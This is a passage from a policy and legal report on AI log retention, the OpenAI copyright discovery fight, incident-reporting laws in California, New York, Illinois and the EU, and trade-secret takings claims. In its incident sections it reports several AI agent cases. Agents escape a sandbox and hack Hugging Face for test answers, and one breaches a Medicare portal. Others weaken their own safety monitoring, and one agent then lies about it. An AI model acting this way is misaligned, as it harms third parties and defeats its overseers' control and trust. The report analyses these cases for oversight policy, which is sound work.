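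A third study by the same pair suggests that some privacy protections increase the supply of data. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing* (2018) compares state laws on genetic privacy, using national health surveys that asked people whether they had taken a genetic test for cancer risk. Laws that required patients' informed consent discouraged testing, probably in part because the consent process drew attention to privacy risks. Laws that let patients control whether others could share their results encouraged testing. Laws against using the results to discriminate had little measurable effect. Few people in the surveys had taken such a test, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

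All these laws protect patients, but only control over later disclosure increased the amount of data collected. This somewhat supports the idea that limits on use can make business customers more willing to accept storage. The analogy is weaker for consumers, because a patient deliberately decides to take a test, whereas few chatbot users read the retention policy before each conversation.

### The order to keep deleted chats

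In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI models. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and the court combined them. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because the logs might show the model reproducing their articles or competing with them, but OpenAI was deleting some of those logs.

At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited privacy laws around the world. By May it had not said that it would preserve those chats without a court order. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether a user had requested the deletion or a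 privacy law required it.

The order put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe, because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under the law of the EU or a member state, not those imposed by an American court. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might have applied, though. OpenAI said it was taking steps to comply with the order while it appealed, but the publishers say it did not comply.

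According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer, the court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting records applied to most ChatGPT plans and ordinary API traffic but not to ChatGPT Enterprise. It also had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their data and the order did not require it to create records.

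Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the two sides agreed in October 2025 to end the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and required OpenAI to preserve data from certain accounts. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but still had to hold the data it had set aside from April to September.

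By OpenAI's account, the lawsuit made it spend several months keeping far more data than it wanted to. The extra data probably did little for safety. Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. If so, a safety researcher who discovered a new kind of failure in August 2025 could not have searched the deleted chats from June, even though OpenAI still had them.

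### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers also demanded the logs, first asking for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million of its tens of billions of conversations, with personal details removed. The publishers accepted, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

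Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that the disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law blog, Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. OpenAI had compared the disclosure to handing over secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein noted that ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily.

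Stein also agreed that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles were relevant. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and whether that defence succeeds depends partly on what ChatGPT usually produces. An outside safety evaluator also needs a representative sample to learn what a system usually produces. If the developer chooses the search terms and hands over only the matches, nobody else can tell what the search missed or how common a behaviour is.

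OpenAI says it complied with the order, but the publishers say it redacted so much when removing personal details that Wang called the sample "unusable" at a hearing on 15 January.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The older logs were valuable because once a developer has fixed a fault, its newer logs no longer show how often the fault used to occur. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. Wang left the privacy terms to a confidential settlement conference.

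### The dispute over what OpenAI deleted

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of consumer chats after the first lawsuit, and that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. According to the motion, Wang described OpenAI's compliance with that order as "an ongoing issue" at a hearing in February 2026. The publishers also say that OpenAI made tens of billions of other chats unsearchable by compressing them, and that it misled the court about its ability to search its data. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown substantial copying.

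OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company told the court that it had not violated a preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

The missing logs matter because OpenAI uses the sample in its defence. According to PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The publishers say that OpenAI had to replace about 10% of the conversations originally selected, because of deletions and processing errors. Nobody can now check whether the lost 2 million contained reproductions at a higher rate than the rest, as they might have if people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to delete the chat. If the rate was ten times as high, the original sample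 would have contained about 46 reproductions instead of 24.

All sides asked the judge in September to decide the main copyright questions without a trial. As of 2 November, they were still waiting for a ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Two opposite pressures

US courts can penalise a company for destroying relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit, but not normally for failing to create a record that no law required. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has the most freedom over what records to keep before a dispute begins, and the legally safest choice may be not to store the data at all.

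Some lawyers concluded from the OpenAI case that companies should keep less data. The law firm Jones Walker wrote in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) that OpenAI's store of tens of billions of logs "made this dispute possible". Attorneys interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) said OpenAI might have avoided its privacy problem by collecting less data and keeping it for a shorter time. Maatman and colleagues instead advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users or regions, so they could comply with a narrow order without keeping everything.

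Hospitals provide some evidence that the fear of litigation can reduce record-keeping. In *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2014), Miller and Tucker found that hospitals were about a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after their states made it easier to use electronic records in court. Hospitals could keep using paper, however, while an AI service produces electronic records whenever it runs, so its developer decides how long to keep them and in what form.

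How a firm stores its logs matters as well as how long it keeps them. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. A developer could therefore keep years of conversations and still find it slow and expensive to search anything older than a month. Litigation gives it little reason to make old logs easier to search, because a good search tool would weaken its argument that searching them for the other side is too burdensome.

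Internal testing creates a similar risk. The publishers say OpenAI had already searched ChatGPT conversations for their content in work it called Project Giraffe, and they sought the data and analyses. When they asked for evaluations done after the lawsuit began, Wang denied the request but left them free to ask again. Such requests may make companies hesitate to measure how often their models misbehave.

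But logs can also help the company that keeps them. OpenAI needs stored conversations to argue that verbatim copying is rare. A developer accused of contributing to a user's death might want to show how its model responded to other users in distress. OpenAI faces several suits alleging psychological harm, and Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that he "absolutely" expects similar demands for logs in them. The chats in those cases are incident data, and families may have no other way to find out what the model wrote to someone before a death.

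### Have developers changed what they log?

OpenAI says it kept more data while the general order was in force and returned to its normal deletion schedule afterwards. This temporary effect of one order is not evidence of a permanent move towards less storage. OpenAI already offered zero data retention before the order, so that product cannot be a response to it.

Anthropic chose to keep some data for longer while it was facing copyright suits. In August 2025, it extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who allowed it to train on their chats. According to OpenAI, Anthropic had also agreed to produce five million conversations in one of its cases. It later withdrew its 30-day rule for business users because customers objected, not because of a lawsuit. The commercial and safety value of the logs apparently outweighed the risk of having to produce them in court.

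Customers may have reacted more than developers did. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, predicted that companies using OpenAI's API might switch to providers whose retention promises a court order had not overridden. The order did not cover customers with zero-retention terms, which gave others a reason to ask for the same terms. There are no published figures on how many customers did either.

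A change in logging could also be hard for outsiders to see, because developers publish their retention periods but rarely say which internal analyses they have stopped running or why.

### Meta's virtual reality research

Former employees accused Meta, Facebook's owner, of this less visible kind of change. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. The Washington Post had reported the allegations the day before, using documents that current and former employees had given Congress. The Post reported that Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive studies after Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. It also reported that the lawyers suggested doing some research under attorney-client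 privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court.

Sattizahn said that during an interview in Germany, a teenager told researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn alleged that a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said the allegations relied on a few examples chosen to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual reality division on social issues, including the safety of young people. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

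Lawyers could approve many studies and still remove the most damaging questions, so the number of studies does not settle the matter. The testimony does not settle it either, because the two former employees saw only part of a large company's research. If their account is right, fear of exposure reduced what Meta tried to find out about its product, much as the economic models of avoided testing predict. The deleted interview is harder to interpret, because either privacy compliance or the suppression of evidence could explain it. If Meta had logged the date of the deletion, its legal basis and who approved it, an investigator could have tested Meta's explanation without Meta having to keep the child's story.

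## What must developers and deployers record and report?

A firm can report an incident only if somebody there knows what happened. For example, a duty to report would not have helped Anthropic explain why its agent deleted jobs on a computing cluster, because the company had no log of the session. The EU requires firms to log what some AI systems do. Three American states require developers to report certain incidents, but do not require them to keep the prompts, outputs or agent logs that would reveal an incident.

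### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its logging rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. The bank's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that scored its customers' loan applications would.

The company that puts such a system on the market under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, must build it to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people spot dangerous situations, monitor the system after its sale and check how the deployer is running it. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A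 credit-scoring provider might therefore log a time, an application number and a score but not the text that the model read. An investigator could use that log to count rejections but not to find out why an application was rejected.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Logs kept for six months would have covered the April intrusions by Anthropic's models, but perhaps not the January one, which the company found only in August. Because EU law imposes the duty to keep logs, the duty also gives a company grounds to refuse a deletion request.

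If the provider stores nothing and the bank holds all the logs, only the bank has to keep them. But the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how its system performs after release, and much of that data has to come from deployers. Deployers must monitor the system, warn the provider about risks and tell it immediately about serious incidents, but the Act gives the provider no general right to see their logs. If a credit model began to reject applicants from one region unfairly, the provider might learn of it only if the bank noticed and told it. A contract could give the provider better access, but a bank that refused to let Anthropic's staff read its prompts might refuse this too.

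Regulators have stronger powers. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, order a company to retain any data the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Officials can also inspect premises and copy records. Such an order is more useful for safety than the retention order in OpenAI's copyright case, because the officials who can demand the data have the job of examining how the system behaves. But it cannot recover data the company has already deleted.

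### When the EU rules start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for requirements on stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

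The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use them.

Published accounts disagree about when providers must start reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives dates in 2027 and 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some AI in regulated products. The discrepancy probably arises because the amendments postponed specific provisions but left the Act's general start date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes. The later dates seem more likely to be correct, because Latvijas Banka also gives them for the classification rules. Until those rules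 apply, no system is legally high-risk, so the reporting duty covers no systems.

Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

### What the reporting laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*). It also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its requirements for published safety frameworks and outside audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

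All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including models the developer has not released. The threshold measures computing power, not ability, so a developer that trains a very capable model efficiently enough has no duty to report its incidents. The laws also share one definition of a critical safety incident, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) introduced. It covers four kinds of event:

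- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

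A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model doing one of several specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

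| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Recipient | Who else may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
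| Illinois SB 315 | Same | 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Same as California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Commission template, published in draft | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |
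| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, root cause, corrective action | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules |

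In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois have shorter reporting deadlines than California, but what triggers a deadline may matter more than its length. A company could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its lawyers finish deciding whether the event meets the definition. A deadline that runs from when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred leaves less room for this argument. But all these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so they may never begin to run if a company doesn't search its logs.

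The Code partly closes this gap. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. A developer would also find it hard to write the required chain of events and root cause analysis without detailed logs, so the Code's duty to report gives it a reason to keep them, unlike the "short and plain statement" the states require.

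The AI Act protects evidence more directly. Until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, it may not alter a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

### Who may read the reports

Incident reports to California are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The California agency must publish anonymised totals in summaries, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* makes the first summary due on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the first for January 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows until January 2029. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise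 a developer's trade secrets.

Outsiders may learn little from California's first summary, because so few companies train models above the threshold. If there is only one report, the agency may have to remove most of the detail to keep the developer anonymous. If there are none, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, something serious fell outside the definition, or developers failed to notice an incident.

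Large developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. These summaries could describe worrying behaviour well before it causes harm. California and Illinois expressly let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York lets its office share both. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects to restrictions of this kind because federal agencies are more likely than a state emergency office to be able to act on a national security threat.

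### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity and confined the agents to an environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

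Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three states use the same definition. The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm. Arnold and Llerena therefore examine the deception category, which applies only if every element is present.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may equally have used every available means of solving the task without trying to hide anything. It is not possible to tell which from public accounts. It might be possible from the agents' logs, but OpenAI holds those and would itself decide whether it had to report.

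The requirement that the behaviour occur outside a test designed to elicit it is easier to meet. OpenAI was running a test, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a test of offensive hacking with the safeguards off was designed to elicit roughly this behaviour.

Arnold and Llerena consider "a materially greater catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a disaster more possible, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. A regulator could still reasonably treat the breach as evidence of greater risk, even though the damage was small, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the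 agents had just carried one out from start to finish.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also identify a deeper problem with the definition. A developer may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the model was deceptive or the risk has grown, yet reports are meant to give the government that kind of information.

A report would not have contained much in any case. Commentators wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. State law does not require any of these details in the initial report, but New York's office could ask for them without a new statute because it can write further rules, including rules on information after an incident.

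The EU Code would probably have fitted the breach better, because it makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable even when no one is killed or injured. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the two models had not been released.

### The Medicare breach and other published cases

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

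An incident with minor effects would not fall under the harm-based categories in the American laws. Even if it had qualified, OpenAI would have sent the report to California's emergency agency, and California's law does not expressly let officials forward it to foreign governments. The state laws also do not require a developer to tell the victim, unless somebody is in imminent physical danger and the victim is the appropriate authority. Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing selected reports with allied governments, which the EU can already do with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

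A reporting deadline would have shortened the three-month delay only if OpenAI knew about the breach and had not told the Australian government. If OpenAI took most of that time to notice the breach, better logs and more frequent searches would have helped more.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

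The case with the false denial is closer to the deception category than the Hugging Face breach is. OpenAI could still argue that the agent did not use the lie to weaken the monitoring, since it lied only afterward, and that neither event showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI reported the case to California, since such a report would be confidential.

These cases show that a developer may publish far more than the law demands. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's list whether its agents misbehave more often than a competitor's, because the competitor may have looked less carefully or published less.

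### When a report depends on an assessment

The quarterly summaries create a similar problem. A large developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so what it has to report depends on how much it assesses. Suppose one developer examines its internal agents every week and finds five worrying episodes in a quarter, while another does one brief review and finds none. The first has to explain five episodes to the state, while the second sends a reassuring summary even though its agents may have behaved worse.

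Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty of this kind rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. The economic models of mandatory disclosure predict the same result. No public evidence shows that any developer has cut its assessments because of the state laws, but the laws are too new for a fair test.

The laws already offer some protection. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage risks from internal use, and must follow it. A developer that commits to monthly assessments, for example, breaks the law if it skips them. But developers write their own frameworks and can commit to less. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors with access to the unredacted documents to check each year whether large developers comply, but the auditors will not be able to make developers commit to more.

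Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. A law might, for example, require developers to examine every model before their staff use it widely, and to search a random sample of internal agent sessions every quarter. The law would also need to make them keep the sessions long enough to search. The second developer would then have to look at roughly as much evidence as the first, and its clean report would mean more. Regulators may choose the wrong tests, as they have with consumer products, but a random sample of full transcripts could reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for.

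Arnold and Llerena would also allow companies to combine and anonymise some reports, so that developers who search hard do not suffer for what they find. They favour regular reports over reports tied to a product launch, when staff may be rushing to finish. METR has made the same argument.

### Would wider reporting produce useless paperwork?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that sweeping reporting rules burden companies and can "backfire" by producing information that is not very useful. He was responding, in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), to a proposal for a national incident database. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities and warned that reports could lead to lawsuits.

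The objection is strong if a law sets its reporting threshold too low. If a law required a report on every alert from a monitor like the one Brown and colleagues tested, officials could not read all the reports, and the developer's safety staff would spend their time writing them. Short deadlines also take staff away from containing an ongoing incident.

Thierer's concern about cost is weaker against a rule that covers confirmed events. OpenAI's 19 published cases would not have overwhelmed even a small government office, though most of them probably fall outside the present definition. The Future Society, the non-profit behind the database proposal, suggested mandatory reports for the most serious events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports for near misses. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require brief reports on a wider range of events,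 including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone. They would reserve detailed reports for the most serious cases and let a company send a simple notice first while it is still dealing with the incident. This would address much of Thierer's concern, although agency staff would still have to decide which brief reports to follow up.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society disputes the point about lawsuits. She told Bloomberg Government that companies in a well-designed system would have documents showing that they had acted responsibly. Such records would help a company that learned from earlier reports and fixed the fault, but they would be evidence against a company that reported the same fault twice and did nothing.

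The fines in New York and Illinois may be too small to change many decisions. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Large developers by definition have annual revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company expects the publicity or lawsuits from reporting to cost more than the fine, the fine alone will not persuade it to report.

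### What the federal bills would change

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Officials would then have evidence from their own tests, whereas under the state laws they depend mostly on what developers choose to look for and report.

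The bills differ in how close they would bring the government to a developer's data:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government could refuse approval until it had the evidence it wanted, but this would do less about models that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach.
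- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could potentially see an incident in an internal test without waiting for the company to decide that it met a legal definition.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If this liability did not depend on what developers knew, it would encourage them to search their logs.

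If business customers keep their own monitoring records, evaluators inside a developer still could not open those records, so the government would probably have to ask the customers for access or obtain a separate legal power.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But the state laws let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state accepts as at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that included independent audits. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators would probably not arrive before the middle of 2028.

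## Can trade secret rights block compelled disclosure?

If California, New York or Illinois published the incident reports that their laws keep confidential, or the logs behind them, a developer could bring a takings claim for the loss of its trade secrets. American courts have decided few such cases. A developer's claim is strongest if the government publishes specific technical details after promising to keep them secret, and much weaker if a regulator demands the same details in confidence.

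### Why AI firms depend on secrecy

Trade secret law is often the only intellectual property protection available to AI developers, as Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). Copyright covers the work of human authors, but a model's weights come from a mathematical training process. Patents cover specific inventions, while much progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how. Unlike patents and copyrights, trade secrets lose their protection once they become public.

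Logs also raise the problem of distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate another using only the original model's inputs and outputs. If a government published a large archive of transcripts so that researchers could study failures, competitors could use it as free training material.

The legal definition of a trade secret covers far more than algorithms and model weights, according to Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. Much of what a safety investigator wants could qualify:

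- **Test methods.** A developer might invent an efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce after hearing its basic idea.
- **Failure records.** Knowledge of what does not work can be a trade secret. A record of failed attempts to stop an agent from deleting files could save a competitor months of work.
- **Monitoring details.** A competitor could copy the rules that decide which requests a classifier flags. Attackers could also use them, which gives developers a separate security reason to withhold them.

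Embarrassment alone does not make information a trade secret. News that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal could drive away OpenAI's customers, but it would not help a competitor build a better agent, though a detailed account of how OpenAI traced the breach might.

### How a takings claim works

The Fifth Amendment does not forbid the government from taking private property for public use, but it requires the government to pay. A court considering a claim over a trade secret works through roughly four questions:

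1. Is the information property? State law largely determines this, and a genuine trade secret usually qualifies.
2. Does the rule remove all economically beneficial use of the property? If so, it is a taking however good the government's reasons are. Judges disagree about whether this total-loss rule applies to anything except land.
3. If the loss is not total, do the three factors from the 1978 case *Penn Central* point to a taking? These are the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, the economic damage, and the character of the government's action. Seizing land looks more like a taking than adjusting the rules of a market does.
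4. If there is a taking, can the owner obtain compensation?

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Koh (2025) describes in detail in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides in the United States had to register them with the federal government and submit health, safety and environmental data. At first, the law did not specify whether officials could publish the data. From 1972, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not disclose the marked data. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to publish all the health, safety and environmental data, but not details such as manufacturing processes.

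The Supreme Court held that disclosing data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law guaranteed secrecy at the time. Monsanto had no such claim for earlier data, since the government had not promised secrecy and the public had long been concerned about pesticides. It also had no claim for later data, because it knew the terms when it submitted the data and could have chosen to sell only abroad. Two equally sensitive toxicity studies could therefore have different protection depending on when Monsanto submitted them.

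*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting secrets. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, and the state could publish them if doing so might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck down the law, though Musser recounts that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a secret recipe was a total loss. The other would have applied the total-loss rule only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. Although Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, the court inferred the companies' expectation of it from a long legal tradition of letting them keep their recipes secret.

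### The Oregon drug-price case

According to Musser, *Philip Morris* remains the only case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a different result in a case about Oregon's drug-price law. The law makes drug companies report costs, profits and the reasons for large price rises. The state posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosing them. The drug industry argued that any use of this public-interest exception would be a taking.

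Koh, writing for the court, rejected the argument. The court reasoned that the companies knew about the exception before they reported, as Monsanto did after 1978, and that drug companies should expect regulation. It added that publication would not always cause a total loss of value, because the state might release only part of a valuable compilation. The third judge dissented on whether Oregon could compel the companies to explain their prices but agreed that the takings claim failed.

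Even after this decision, a company could win a case over a particular secret. The industry had challenged the law before Oregon published any secrets, so it had to show that every possible use of the exception would be unconstitutional.

The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, 2026, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*). On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a brief supporting the industry, which warns that if Oregon wins, governments could demand any information they think consumers might find interesting. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, endorses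 this warning in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (2026).

That warning overstates the court's reasoning on trade secrets, which relied on the importance of the information and on drug companies' long experience of regulation. Both points matter for AI. Developers can reply that nobody regulated them closely when they built their systems, but their young industry also lacks the long tradition of secrecy that helped the tobacco companies.

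### What happened in xAI v. Bonta?

xAI has its own case against a California law, AB 2013. This law concerns training data rather than deployment or incident data. Since 1 January 2026 developers have had to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, covering twelve topics such as the sources of the data, their approximate size and whether they include copyrighted material. The law covers models released since 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets.

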